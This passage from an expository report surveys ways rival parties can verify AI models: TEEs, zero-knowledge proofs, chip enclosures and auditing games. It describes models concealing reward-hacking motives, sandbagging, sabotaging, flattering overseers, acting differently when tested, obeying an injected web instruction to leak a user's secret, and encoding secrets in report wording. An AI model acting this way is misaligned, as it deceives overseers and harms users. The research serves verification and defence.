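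In a purchase, for example, the program could read the buyer's price limit and the seller's cost and report only whether a deal is possible. Both sides could read a program this short in a minute. Testing an AI model is harder because the code that runs the model is secret, and the evaluator can't approve a program it isn't allowed to read. Trask and colleagues therefore let the developer hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions perform operations such as adding and multiplying large arrays of numbers, and none of them can send data out of the TEE. The evaluator doesn't learn how the model works, but it knows that the hidden code can't leak its test questions.

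An attestation identifies the software that is running but does not show that the software is safe. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that a program inside a TEE can still use the network or write to disk, so somebody has to check that it doesn't. The host can also switch the machine off at any time, leaving the inspector without a result.

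### Tests with stand-ins and with a real model

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes OpenMined's 2024 trial of a TEE with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which used stand-ins for both sides' secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model whose weights OpenAI had published years earlier, instead of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset instead of its confidential tests. The trial ran on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that supports a TEE, in Microsoft's cloud.

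Each organization put its asset on its own server, next to a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write test code using only the mocks. After both organizations reviewed and approved the code, the TEE received the two real assets, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. The researcher could still see the model's whole architecture.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on the computation. Two trading agents with seconds to close a deal could not wait that long, but their owners could approve a program once and reuse it.

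Google DeepMind later repeated the exercise with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller proprietary models, inside a TEE. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers that MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks, had held in reserve and never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

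Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge the test's gaps in their 2026 paper. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not check all of the code that handled its questions, because rewriting Gemini's code to use only approved functions would have taken too much work. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report. The test shows that a developer will put a commercial model into such a system and that the system works when everyone is honest. The evaluators would have had much less protection against a dishonest Google than the full design offers.

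The test was also limited in scale, since it used a single H100 and the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details. Harack wrote in April 2026 that the method from that trial "could be applied at scale today". That seems right for many tests of small models, but in November Trask and colleagues still listed clusters of TEEs as future work. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

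### What a correct answer can reveal

Even a perfect TEE releases a result, which can reveal a secret. Suppose the program in the purchase reports a fair price of 80 to both sides, midway between the buyer's limit of 100 and the seller's cost of 60. The buyer knows its limit, so it can work out the seller's cost (2 × 80 − 100 = 60), and the seller can work out the buyer's limit in the same way. This may not matter if they never trade again, but in the next negotiation each side would know roughly the worst price the other would accept.

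Leakage can be measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities. If the seller initially considers every whole number from 1 to 100 equally likely to be the buyer's limit, the limit contains about 6.6 bits, and the price reveals all of them. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Small leaks can still add up over many inspections, as they would in monthly reports from a data center.

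Daley therefore wants engineers to measure what leaks when an inspector asks repeatedly or combines the answers with other data. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He cautions that this work does not establish that a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state has filterability, meaning that the inspected side can verify what the monitor collected and passed on.

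An inspector can also pass on secrets without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyzes AI systems that hide information in tiny adjustments to their answers. In its mathematical model, the adjustments can be too small to affect accuracy much, yet the amount of information disclosed grows at least in proportion to the length of the exchange until it levels off. Someone who checked only whether the inspector's report was correct would miss this. Limiting the report's length and precision might help, but either limit could make it less accurate.

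Shiina and colleagues built a system that lets users see leaks after they happen. Before any data based on a user's information leaves the TEE for a third party or the service's operator, the system records the data's exact contents, its recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read. In a demonstration with invented data, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. A web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret elsewhere. The agent obeyed it and told the user only the opening hours, but the log showed what the agent had sent. Logging added about 0.4% to the time agents needed for a standard set of tasks.

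A log like this would give the inspected side part of the filterability Daley asks for. But Shiina and colleagues assume that the service's operator avoids hidden codes because the log would preserve evidence of them. A rival has more reason than that operator to use hidden codes. Also, by the time a developer found its training method in the log, it would already have lost the secret.

### Proofs that hide the weights

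Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a TEE merely shifts trust to the chipmaker's keys, the TEE's firmware and its resistance to leaks. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because its guarantee is mathematical. It shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the claim is usually that certain weights produced a certain output from a certain input.

The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which serves the same purpose as the fingerprints in escrow. For each answer, it encodes the intermediate numbers in the calculation as polynomials and commits to them. The verifier then asks for their values at random points and checks that these are consistent with each other.

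A few such checks can expose a single false number among billions, because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is about a million (2^20) and the verifier chooses at random from 2^124 points, a false calculation passes with probability at most 2^20/2^124, or 2^−104. Real systems use many linked checks, each of which relies on this kind of reasoning. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer mixes in random numbers that hide the true values.

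These proofs now take much less computation. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compares his system with the earlier zkLLM and with FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026. Song's FlashProve-Next is a separate project. Model size here means the number of learned values in the weights.

| System | Largest model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per answer | Yes |
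| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 word fragments | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, of which each fragment uses 16.15 billion | About 3.7 minutes for 24 texts of 1,024 fragments | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 0.6 billion in a complete run | 450 seconds per answer | By design; the security proof for the fast version is unfinished |

The times are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different chips and proved different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next fragment after a given text, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choices made in writing it. But proving still takes far longer than running the model. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself, and Song puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment needs to read the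 same text.

The developer also has to change its model. Ordinary AI chips round numbers in ways that depend on the order of operations, so the same input can give slightly different results. Solberg and Anthropic replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next fragment as the original 86.3% of the time. If Pharcos wanted to prove its agent's answers this way, the agent would also have to run on the whole-number version when it negotiates.

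Song's system avoids this by checking random samples of the original calculation within a margin for rounding. If half of the calculation is false, each sample has a one in two chance of missing the fraud, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^−105. Even a cheat who tries 2^64 times succeeds with a probability of only about 2^−41. But a provider that falsifies just under half of the work may pass. Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the text. It would catch a seller that secretly switched to a cheaper model, but not one that changed a single number in a quotation.

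*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds. Its guarantee depends on how consistently an observed pattern holds, namely that models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal activity.

Proofs of training are much further from practical use, and published ones cover small models or light retraining. Developers could wait longer for these proofs because they rarely train models, but the proofs would be very expensive. If proving a training run also took 41 to 50 times the computation, the proof for a $200 million run would cost $8 billion to $10 billion.

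Zero-knowledge proofs have a further drawback for mutual inspection, because they hide only the prover's secrets. The developer runs the calculation, so it sees the evaluator's questions. The commitment fixes the weights, so the developer cannot change the model afterward, but the evaluator cannot safely reuse the questions.

Solberg reports a cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 fragments. At that rate, proving the answers to 300 questions of that length would cost only about $19 and take one chip just under eight hours. However, each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. He therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

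### Facts from outside the computer

A proof about a model's weights can show that PhosAgro is dealing with the model it was promised. Checking whether that model lies also requires outside facts, such as how much reagent is in the warehouse, and sometimes human judgment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks of this kind. In one example, a company wants to convince a partner that a drug molecule has passed certain laboratory tests without revealing its structure. The paper calls the outside source of answers an oracle, and both the prover and the verifier can query it.

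They prove that no zero-knowledge method works for every such check, even if both sides can spend much longer on the proof than the original computation took. A simplified case shows why. Suppose there are 2^20 possible molecules (about a million) and 20 tests, and each molecule has an independent 50% chance of passing each test. Each molecule then has about a one in a million chance of passing all 20, so there is roughly a 37% chance that none does.

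A company claims to know a molecule that passes. A cheat could pick any molecule and behave exactly as an honest company would if that molecule had passed. The verifier can expose the cheat only by asking the oracle about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. A verifier that a cheat cannot fool will therefore also learn an honest company's secret. Chiesa and colleagues extend the result to debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge.

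The theorem rules out a universal method, and its proof assumes an oracle whose answers are random, so particular checks with more structure may still be possible. Chiesa and colleagues also offer a general way around the problem by having the oracle sign each answer. Every such check then has a zero-knowledge proof, assuming only that hash functions exist for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

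If an independent warehouse operator signed a record of Pharcos's stock, Pharcos could prove that its agent's statements matched the record without revealing the record or the weights. PhosAgro would have to trust the operator to sign only true records and protect its signing key. This brings back a trusted third party, but the operator would know only how much reagent is in stock.

### Hardware designed for rival states

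Harack thinks commercial trusted execution environments are probably good enough for commercial models, but their makers did not design them to resist a great power. He suggests that a state run its AI on hardware that produces cryptographic commitments to its computations. Inspectors could later check the committed data in a neutral data center. He expects a robust version to take a few years of research and engineering.

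*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a trusted device around every AI chip. A second processor would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip and monitor all data going in and out. It could certify that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train without revealing the exact figure, or report a test result without revealing the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could also destroy the chip. The entire design would be public, so both sides could study it.

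The same device could enforce rules, for instance by blocking a large training job that lacked several states' approval. It might also stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months. Whoever controlled the updates could shut down a rival's data centers, so states would have to share that control. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but nobody had built one when they wrote. They expect early versions to compromise on security, and they say it would be very hard to detect that someone had trained a model to do badly on a test.

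In a report RAND released in July 2025, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its AI chips, so that verification doesn't rely on any single device. They also rate how close each method is to being ready.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
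| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips; the taps and the analysis need development |
| Analog sensors | Meters track signs such as power use, and trusted chips repeat part of the declared work | Could fit existing chips; technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to implement; effectiveness unclear |
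| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Simple, with precedents; depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies and surveillance look for violations | Already in use; outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that need no new technology all depend on people. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around the other three until engineers make substantial progress. They designed all six to monitor thousands of chips over several months, so none would help a buyer check a sales agent. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* extends the idea of network taps, using repeated calculations and physical monitoring so that the two sides need not trust the same chips. The system would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

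The evidence for these technologies varies a great deal:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tested with real secrets | Google DeepMind's TEE, with a small model on one chip |
| Tested with public models or invented data | The 2024 OpenMined trial, Sable, FlashProve, FlashProve-Next, the disclosure log |
| Established only in theory | Zero-knowledge checks that use signed outside facts |
| Designed but not built | Petrie and colleagues' enclosures, a full system of network taps, the neutral data center |

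### When the inspected party owns the machine

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs), called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Together, they broke protections on Intel and AMD server processors, and TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. All three required physical access to the machine, but the equipment cost about $1,000 or less. Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise their products will resist physical attacks of this kind.

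TEE.fail is the most worrying of the three for inspection, because the researchers extracted keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can produce a genuine-looking attestation for an unprotected program. An operator with the right equipment and enough time alone with the machine may be able to break a TEE's guarantees without colluding with the chip's manufacturer, although Trask and colleagues argue that such collusion would be necessary.

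Most customers of a large cloud company face little risk from physical attacks on the hardware, because the company guards its buildings and would lose business if customers caught it attacking their machines. A developer that hosts its own inspection, however, can take the machine apart in private and has a strong motive to do so. It could read the evaluator's questions, or forge the attestation and send back results from a different model. If the inspector hosts the machine instead, the inspector could copy the developer's weights.

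In the 2026 test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. AVERI had little reason to expect Google to attack, since Google would have risked its reputation to gain only some test questions. OpenAI or a Chinese developer might not accept the same terms. The 2024 trial had a better arrangement for rivals, because Microsoft ran the machine but owned neither the model nor the questions.

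The same weakness affects agents that check each other during a deal. If Pharcos's agent runs on Pharcos's own computer, an attestation from that computer is only as reliable as Pharcos can be trusted not to tamper with the machine. The sealed program in the travel contract, which blocks any booking that breaks the agreed terms, would have this problem if the travel agency hosted it. So would AI agents negotiating inside a TEE that belongs to one of them.

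PhosAgro and Pharcos could reduce the risk by renting a TEE from a cloud company that neither controls. That might well be enough for a sale worth $322,600. The American and Chinese governments would struggle to agree on any third party, so they would probably need something like the guarded rooms that Baker and colleagues propose. Both states would still need people to guard the machine that does the inspecting.

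## Experiments with human and AI inspectors

A guarded machine is useful only if the inspector inside can find what it is looking for. Researchers measure this with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret flaw and another team tries to discover it. In several of these games the auditor was an AI agent, and these are the closest evidence on how well one AI system could inspect another. None of them involved a rival's commercial agent before a real deal.

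### Searching for a hidden motive

For an auditing game in 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to be motivated by reward hacking and to conceal this motive. Reward hacking means chasing a high score in training instead of doing what the score is supposed to measure. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). To win, a team had to identify the motive as well as the habits.

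*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the team that failed was limited to an API, while deeper access included the weights and the training data.

Four teams are too few to support firm conclusions. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The game also provided weights and training data together, so it can't show which of them helped. This matters because a developer might agree to reveal one but not the other.

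AI auditors can replay the game from scratch as often as researchers like, while people can't replay it once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internal activity. It found the motive in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

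The tools for reading internal activity helped mainly by leading the investigator to the suspicious training data, which a rival might never see. In May 2026 Anthropic tried a method that doesn't need that data. One modified copy of the inspected model turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the snapshot from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that make the rebuilt snapshot accurate. Without the training data, an AI auditor using these explanations found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

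This exchange would be difficult for rivals, because somebody has to hold the weights to make and train the two copies. The explanations are also unreliable in their details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that they usually get the theme right but may invent specifics. For example, an explanation of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. An inspector that relied on one such sentence to accuse a rival's agent of lying could easily be mistaken.

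The method did detect signs that a model suspected it was being tested, which an inspector could miss by reading only the model's answers. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations suggested this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never stated it. The figure was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. If Pharcos's agent can tell an inspection from a sale, its good behavior during the inspection is weaker evidence about how it will sell reagent.

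### When chatting beats looking inside

AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. None of the models reveals its behavior when asked directly. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments) and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if at least one was right.

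| What the auditor could do besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Write the beginning of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Use any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
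| Read summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Push the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best techniques count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but many paying customers couldn't use them because they require control over the raw text that reaches the model. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, for example, OpenAI's API did not let Anthropic write the beginning of an answer. A developer could give an inspector this control without revealing any weights.

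Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity gave mixed results. They raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned their behavior from documents describing it and received the milder training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools made the auditor slightly worse. Pushing a model toward honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on them.

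A developer that wanted to deceive a rival would presumably choose the training that was hardest to detect. In AuditBench, the hardest models to inspect had been taught the behavior through example conversations and then strongly trained not to confess to it. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One hidden behavior resembles an agent that treats its inspectors differently. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The auditor followed up on this clue and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with milder training.

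Planted flaws may also make white-box tools look better than they are. In another test, Anthropic let AI predictors examine a model's internal activity up to five times with one of three tools, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. Predictors with these tools did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

### Trading access for more questions

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an inspector can make up for shallow access with more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to detect lies told by four open-weight language models, and varied how much information each network had access to. They scored each network by the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

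| Example replies | Text and word probabilities only | With one layer of internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 3,000 did not quite make up for the missing layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A developer might therefore give an inspector access to that one layer and keep the rest hidden. This could be safer than providing more examples, because a rival could use 3,000 replies to train its own model more effectively than 100, although internal signals could also expose some of the weights. Extra examples could replace the missing layers only for Mistral's model.

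The detectors were trained on models told to lie about simple facts. On other kinds of lie, the average score of detectors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. They did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral models whose answers under pressure differed from their answers in neutral conditions. Extra access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the detector had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. PhosAgro would be looking for lies told to win a sale, and a detector trained on other kinds of lie might miss them.

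In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer that receives a question, secretly runs its model on a different one and reports that answer. They used 1,500 small classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. An auditor that saw only the final answers scored 0.5 however many questions it asked, because a swapped answer looks plausible. Access to the classifier's raw score and all its internal layers raised the auditor's average by about 0.19. Attestation addresses the same problem more directly.

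Outside inspectors often get less access than the auditors in these experiments. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, had seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

### Honest models that fail

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behavior, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests, and the other team had to identify those two.

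The second team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two models that hid their abilities and wrongly concluded that all three honest models were hiding theirs. Once it could also retrain the models, it found the one it had missed, which raised its score to two out of five, still below the two and a half that coin flips would average. The honest models had strange but harmless habits, which the first team had added to confuse the auditors.

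False accusations like these would ruin an inspection agreement. Inspection deters cheating only if a cheat is more likely to fail it than an honest party, and here the honest models did worse. Five models are too few to establish a rate. The auditors also faced opponents who were trying to fool them, but a suspicious rival would assume the same of a real inspection. The method that worked best also requires access to retrain the model, which the AI Security Institute notes outside testers don't always have.

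Auditors do much better against models that aren't hiding their behavior. In a test published in January 2026, Anthropic gave a human auditor and an AI auditing agent five models, three of which sabotaged work inside the company. The pair identified all three saboteurs and cleared the two normal models. Coin flips would get all five right one time in 32. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result applies more to a careless developer than to a deceitful one.

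### An agent that reads a secret and forgets it

Better access makes an inspector more dangerous to the inspected side, unless the inspector can forget. Stephenson and colleagues designed what they call NDAI agreements for the disclosure paradox, in which a buyer must see a secret to judge it and then need not pay. The name adds AI to NDA, the usual abbreviation for a non-disclosure agreement. Stephenson and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

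1. The seller has an invention and knows what it is worth. The buyer doesn't.
2. Each side decides whether to send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment (TEE). If either refuses, they are back to bargaining without protection.
3. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
4. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent. They bargain, and each one either accepts a price or exits.
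5. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller together. If either exits, the TEE deletes everything and shuts down.

The agents split the gain from the deal equally. If the invention is worth 0.8 and the seller could realize 40% of that alone (0.32), a deal creates another 0.48. Each side gets half of that gain, so the seller ends up with 0.56 and the buyer with 0.24. Without the TEE, the seller would disclose nothing and get 0.32, and the buyer would get nothing. In general, the seller's share of the value is (1 + α)/2, where α is the fraction it could realize alone.

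Real agents make mistakes, but the budget limits how much a buyer's agent can overpay, and a seller's agent can reject an offer that is too low. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement still works with surprisingly large errors. However, their formula shows that with the largest errors they analyze, the buyer gains on average only if α is below about 0.09. In this example α is 0.4, so the buyer would not gain on average with errors that large.

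The researchers would rather use an agent that sees the whole secret than a cryptographic proof of selected facts, and they explain why with a joke. A buyer asks for proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, pays for what it assumes is a forklift, and receives an elephant. The proof was valid, but the buyer hadn't known what else to ask. Escrow with a fixed list of questions has the same weakness.

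*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) provides a more general theory of forgetting. Game theory normally assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun add an imaginary pill that permanently erases chosen memories. Whoever takes the pill remembers taking it, and the other players can see that they took it.

In one example, an American agent wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names, but the KGB won't pay for names it hasn't checked. With the pill, it can read the list and then forget it if it decides not to buy. Forgetting could also make information usable only once, or stop a bargainer from using the other side's past offers against them.

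The buyer has to make its commitment before it reads the list, because afterward it would rather refuse to pay and keep the memory. Schlegel and Sun suggest that a trusted execution environment (TEE) could enforce this commitment for a language model, whereas an agent on its owner's computer might leave a hidden copy of what it learned. Their argument is theoretical, but it applies directly to one AI system inspecting another.

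### How large a secret the machines can protect

The company that runs a TEE might break into it. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among TEEs run by different companies, so that any k of them can recover it together and a smaller group learns nothing. Let p be the chance that a company is caught if it breaks into its own machine, and C the penalty it then pays. If k companies conspire and the risks are independent, they all escape notice with probability (1 − p)^k. Each then gains a k-th of the secret's value. Conspiring doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

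k(1 − (1 − p)^k)C / (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5 and k = 3, the conspirators escape one time in eight and the limit is 21C. A penalty of $100 million would protect a secret worth up to $2.1 billion.

That is more than ten times the training costs RAND cited for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. But a thief who copies a leading model also gains customers and time, which could be worth far more than that. A 50% chance of detection is also optimistic. With a 0.5% chance, the same $100 million penalty would protect only about $4.5 million.

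Stephenson and colleagues use 0.5% in their own estimate, but they assume that larger conspiracies are easier to notice and that each company would lose about $7.5 billion if caught. They arrive at a ceiling of roughly $1 billion and call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". The formula is of little use for states, since a government could reimburse the penalty or protect the conspirators from it.

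The calculation also assumes that the machines fail independently. If they share a flaw, someone who can open one can open them all, and k is effectively 1. The limit then falls from $2.1 billion to $100 million, or to zero if the break-in leaves no trace. An outside attacker might not face the penalty. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that their main result assumes secure hardware, and recommend further protection against physical access. Using TEEs from different manufacturers would help, but the physical attacks of 2025 worked on both Intel and AMD processors.

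A seller whose invention is worth more than the limit can disclose only part of it. Partial disclosure is reasonable for a chemical process with several steps, but an inspector would learn very little about how a model behaves from half of its weights.

### Agents that don't use the protection

The theory assumes that the seller's agent will disclose information freely inside the TEE. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models from six developers. Each model played a seller's agent answering a buyer's request for the technical details of an invention. They ran each model five times on each of ten inventions under each of four conditions, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each answer from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

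| What the seller's agent was told | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and a check of the attestation succeeds | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but the check fails | 0.091 |

An unsupported statement in the prompt raised disclosure by almost half, and a successful check added very little more. A failed check reduced disclosure in every model. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can recognize danger but can't reliably verify safety.

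A successful check had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 0.750 to 0.219 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 disclosed nearly everything once the prompt mentioned a TEE, and still disclosed 0.437 after a failed check. A company that used GPT-5.2 to negotiate might therefore reveal much of its secret on a machine that had just failed the check.

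GPT-4o's fall may reflect trouble using the checking tool rather than distrust, since it disclosed nothing in at least half of its runs with a successful check. The experiment had no condition with an irrelevant tool, so it can't separate the two explanations. The agents' prompt also included a warning that real TEEs are not perfectly secure and an instruction to weigh the risk of leaks, so some caution was reasonable.

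Bottazzi and Park used no real TEE and invented the attestation results, partly to save money. The bigger obstacle to a real test is that a working TEE would hide the answers they wanted to score. The experiment dates from March 2026, and newer models may respond differently.

An owner can have an ordinary program, rather than the agent, check the attestation and hand over the secret only if the check succeeds. This removes the danger of the agent believing a false statement in its prompt, but it doesn't help with an agent that stays silent when it is safe to talk.

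Silence may have spoiled an earlier trial, in which Bottazzi and Park had language models play Diplomacy, a board game where players negotiate alliances and can betray them. In some games, the players could negotiate under NDAI rules, which kept their plans secret unless they reached a pact. Bottazzi and Park expected more alliances under these rules, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones, sent fewer messages and played more selfishly.

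They suspect that the players didn't recognize the protection, which led them to the disclosure experiment. Another possibility is that failed talks are useful in a long game. Two players who discuss a plan and don't agree still learn something about each other, and may trust each other more next time. If the rules erase that conversation, the players lose what they learned. Companies that trade repeatedly might have the same problem with inspectors that forget everything.

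### What the inspector's report can carry

Erasing an inspector's memory does not remove information it has already put in its report. If the report has 300 places where two wordings are equally accurate, the inspector's choices could encode 300 bits. A buyer's price limit between 1 and 100 takes only seven bits to encode.

An inspector could hide the code better by favoring one wording only slightly. It might choose the first wording 55% of the time if a secret answer is yes and 45% of the time if it is no. No sentence would look odd, but a reader who knew the code and counted the wordings would guess the answer correctly about 96% of the time.

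*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyzes debates in which one AI system reports a long series of probabilities and the judge checks only a number that an opponent challenges, allowing a small margin of error. The first system can leak a secret by shifting its numbers within that margin. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the amount leaked, until the whole secret is revealed. The proposed remedy is to check whether the numbers are consistently biased over several rounds. This leaves less room for leaking but gives the judge more work, and it does not guarantee confidentiality.

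An inspector working for a rival would have the same freedom as these debaters. Limiting the inspector's report to a few fixed answers would remove most of that freedom, but it would also prevent the inspector from reporting a surprise like the elephant.

Even a refusal can reveal information about an invention's value. In the earlier example, the seller's agent asks for 70% of the invention's value. If a buyer gives its agent a budget of 0.5 and gets no deal, it could infer that the invention is worth more than about 0.71. The buyer could narrow this estimate by returning with different budgets, so the seller would have to limit the number of attempts.

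### When the secret is the agent itself

NDAI agreements are for selling inventions, and several parts would have to change before PhosAgro and Pharcos could use them to inspect each other's agents. The most important change is to the last step, in which a successful sale gives the buyer the invention. PhosAgro must not get a copy of Pharcos's agent, so the TEE would have to delete the agent whether it passed or failed, and release only the verdict.

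The rule for dividing the gain would also no longer apply, since neither firm is buying the other's agent. Each would accept inspection to get a better deal on the reagent. The firms would still need proof that the agent in the later negotiation was the one they had inspected. A buyer of an invention doesn't need such proof because it already has the thing it examined.

Judging an agent is also harder than judging an invention. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the buyer's agent can learn what an invention is worth by reading it, but the AI auditors in these experiments often failed to find a single planted flaw. Unlike an invention, an agent can recognize that it is being inspected, behave well until the inspection ends, or try to persuade the inspector to pass it.

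If Pharcos's agent passed the inspection and then lied about its stock, the TEE would already have erased the evidence of what the inspector missed. The promise to keep no data in OpenAI and Anthropic's draft agreement would have had much the same effect. The two firms could keep an encrypted record that opens only if both agree or an arbitrator orders it, but someone would have to guard it.
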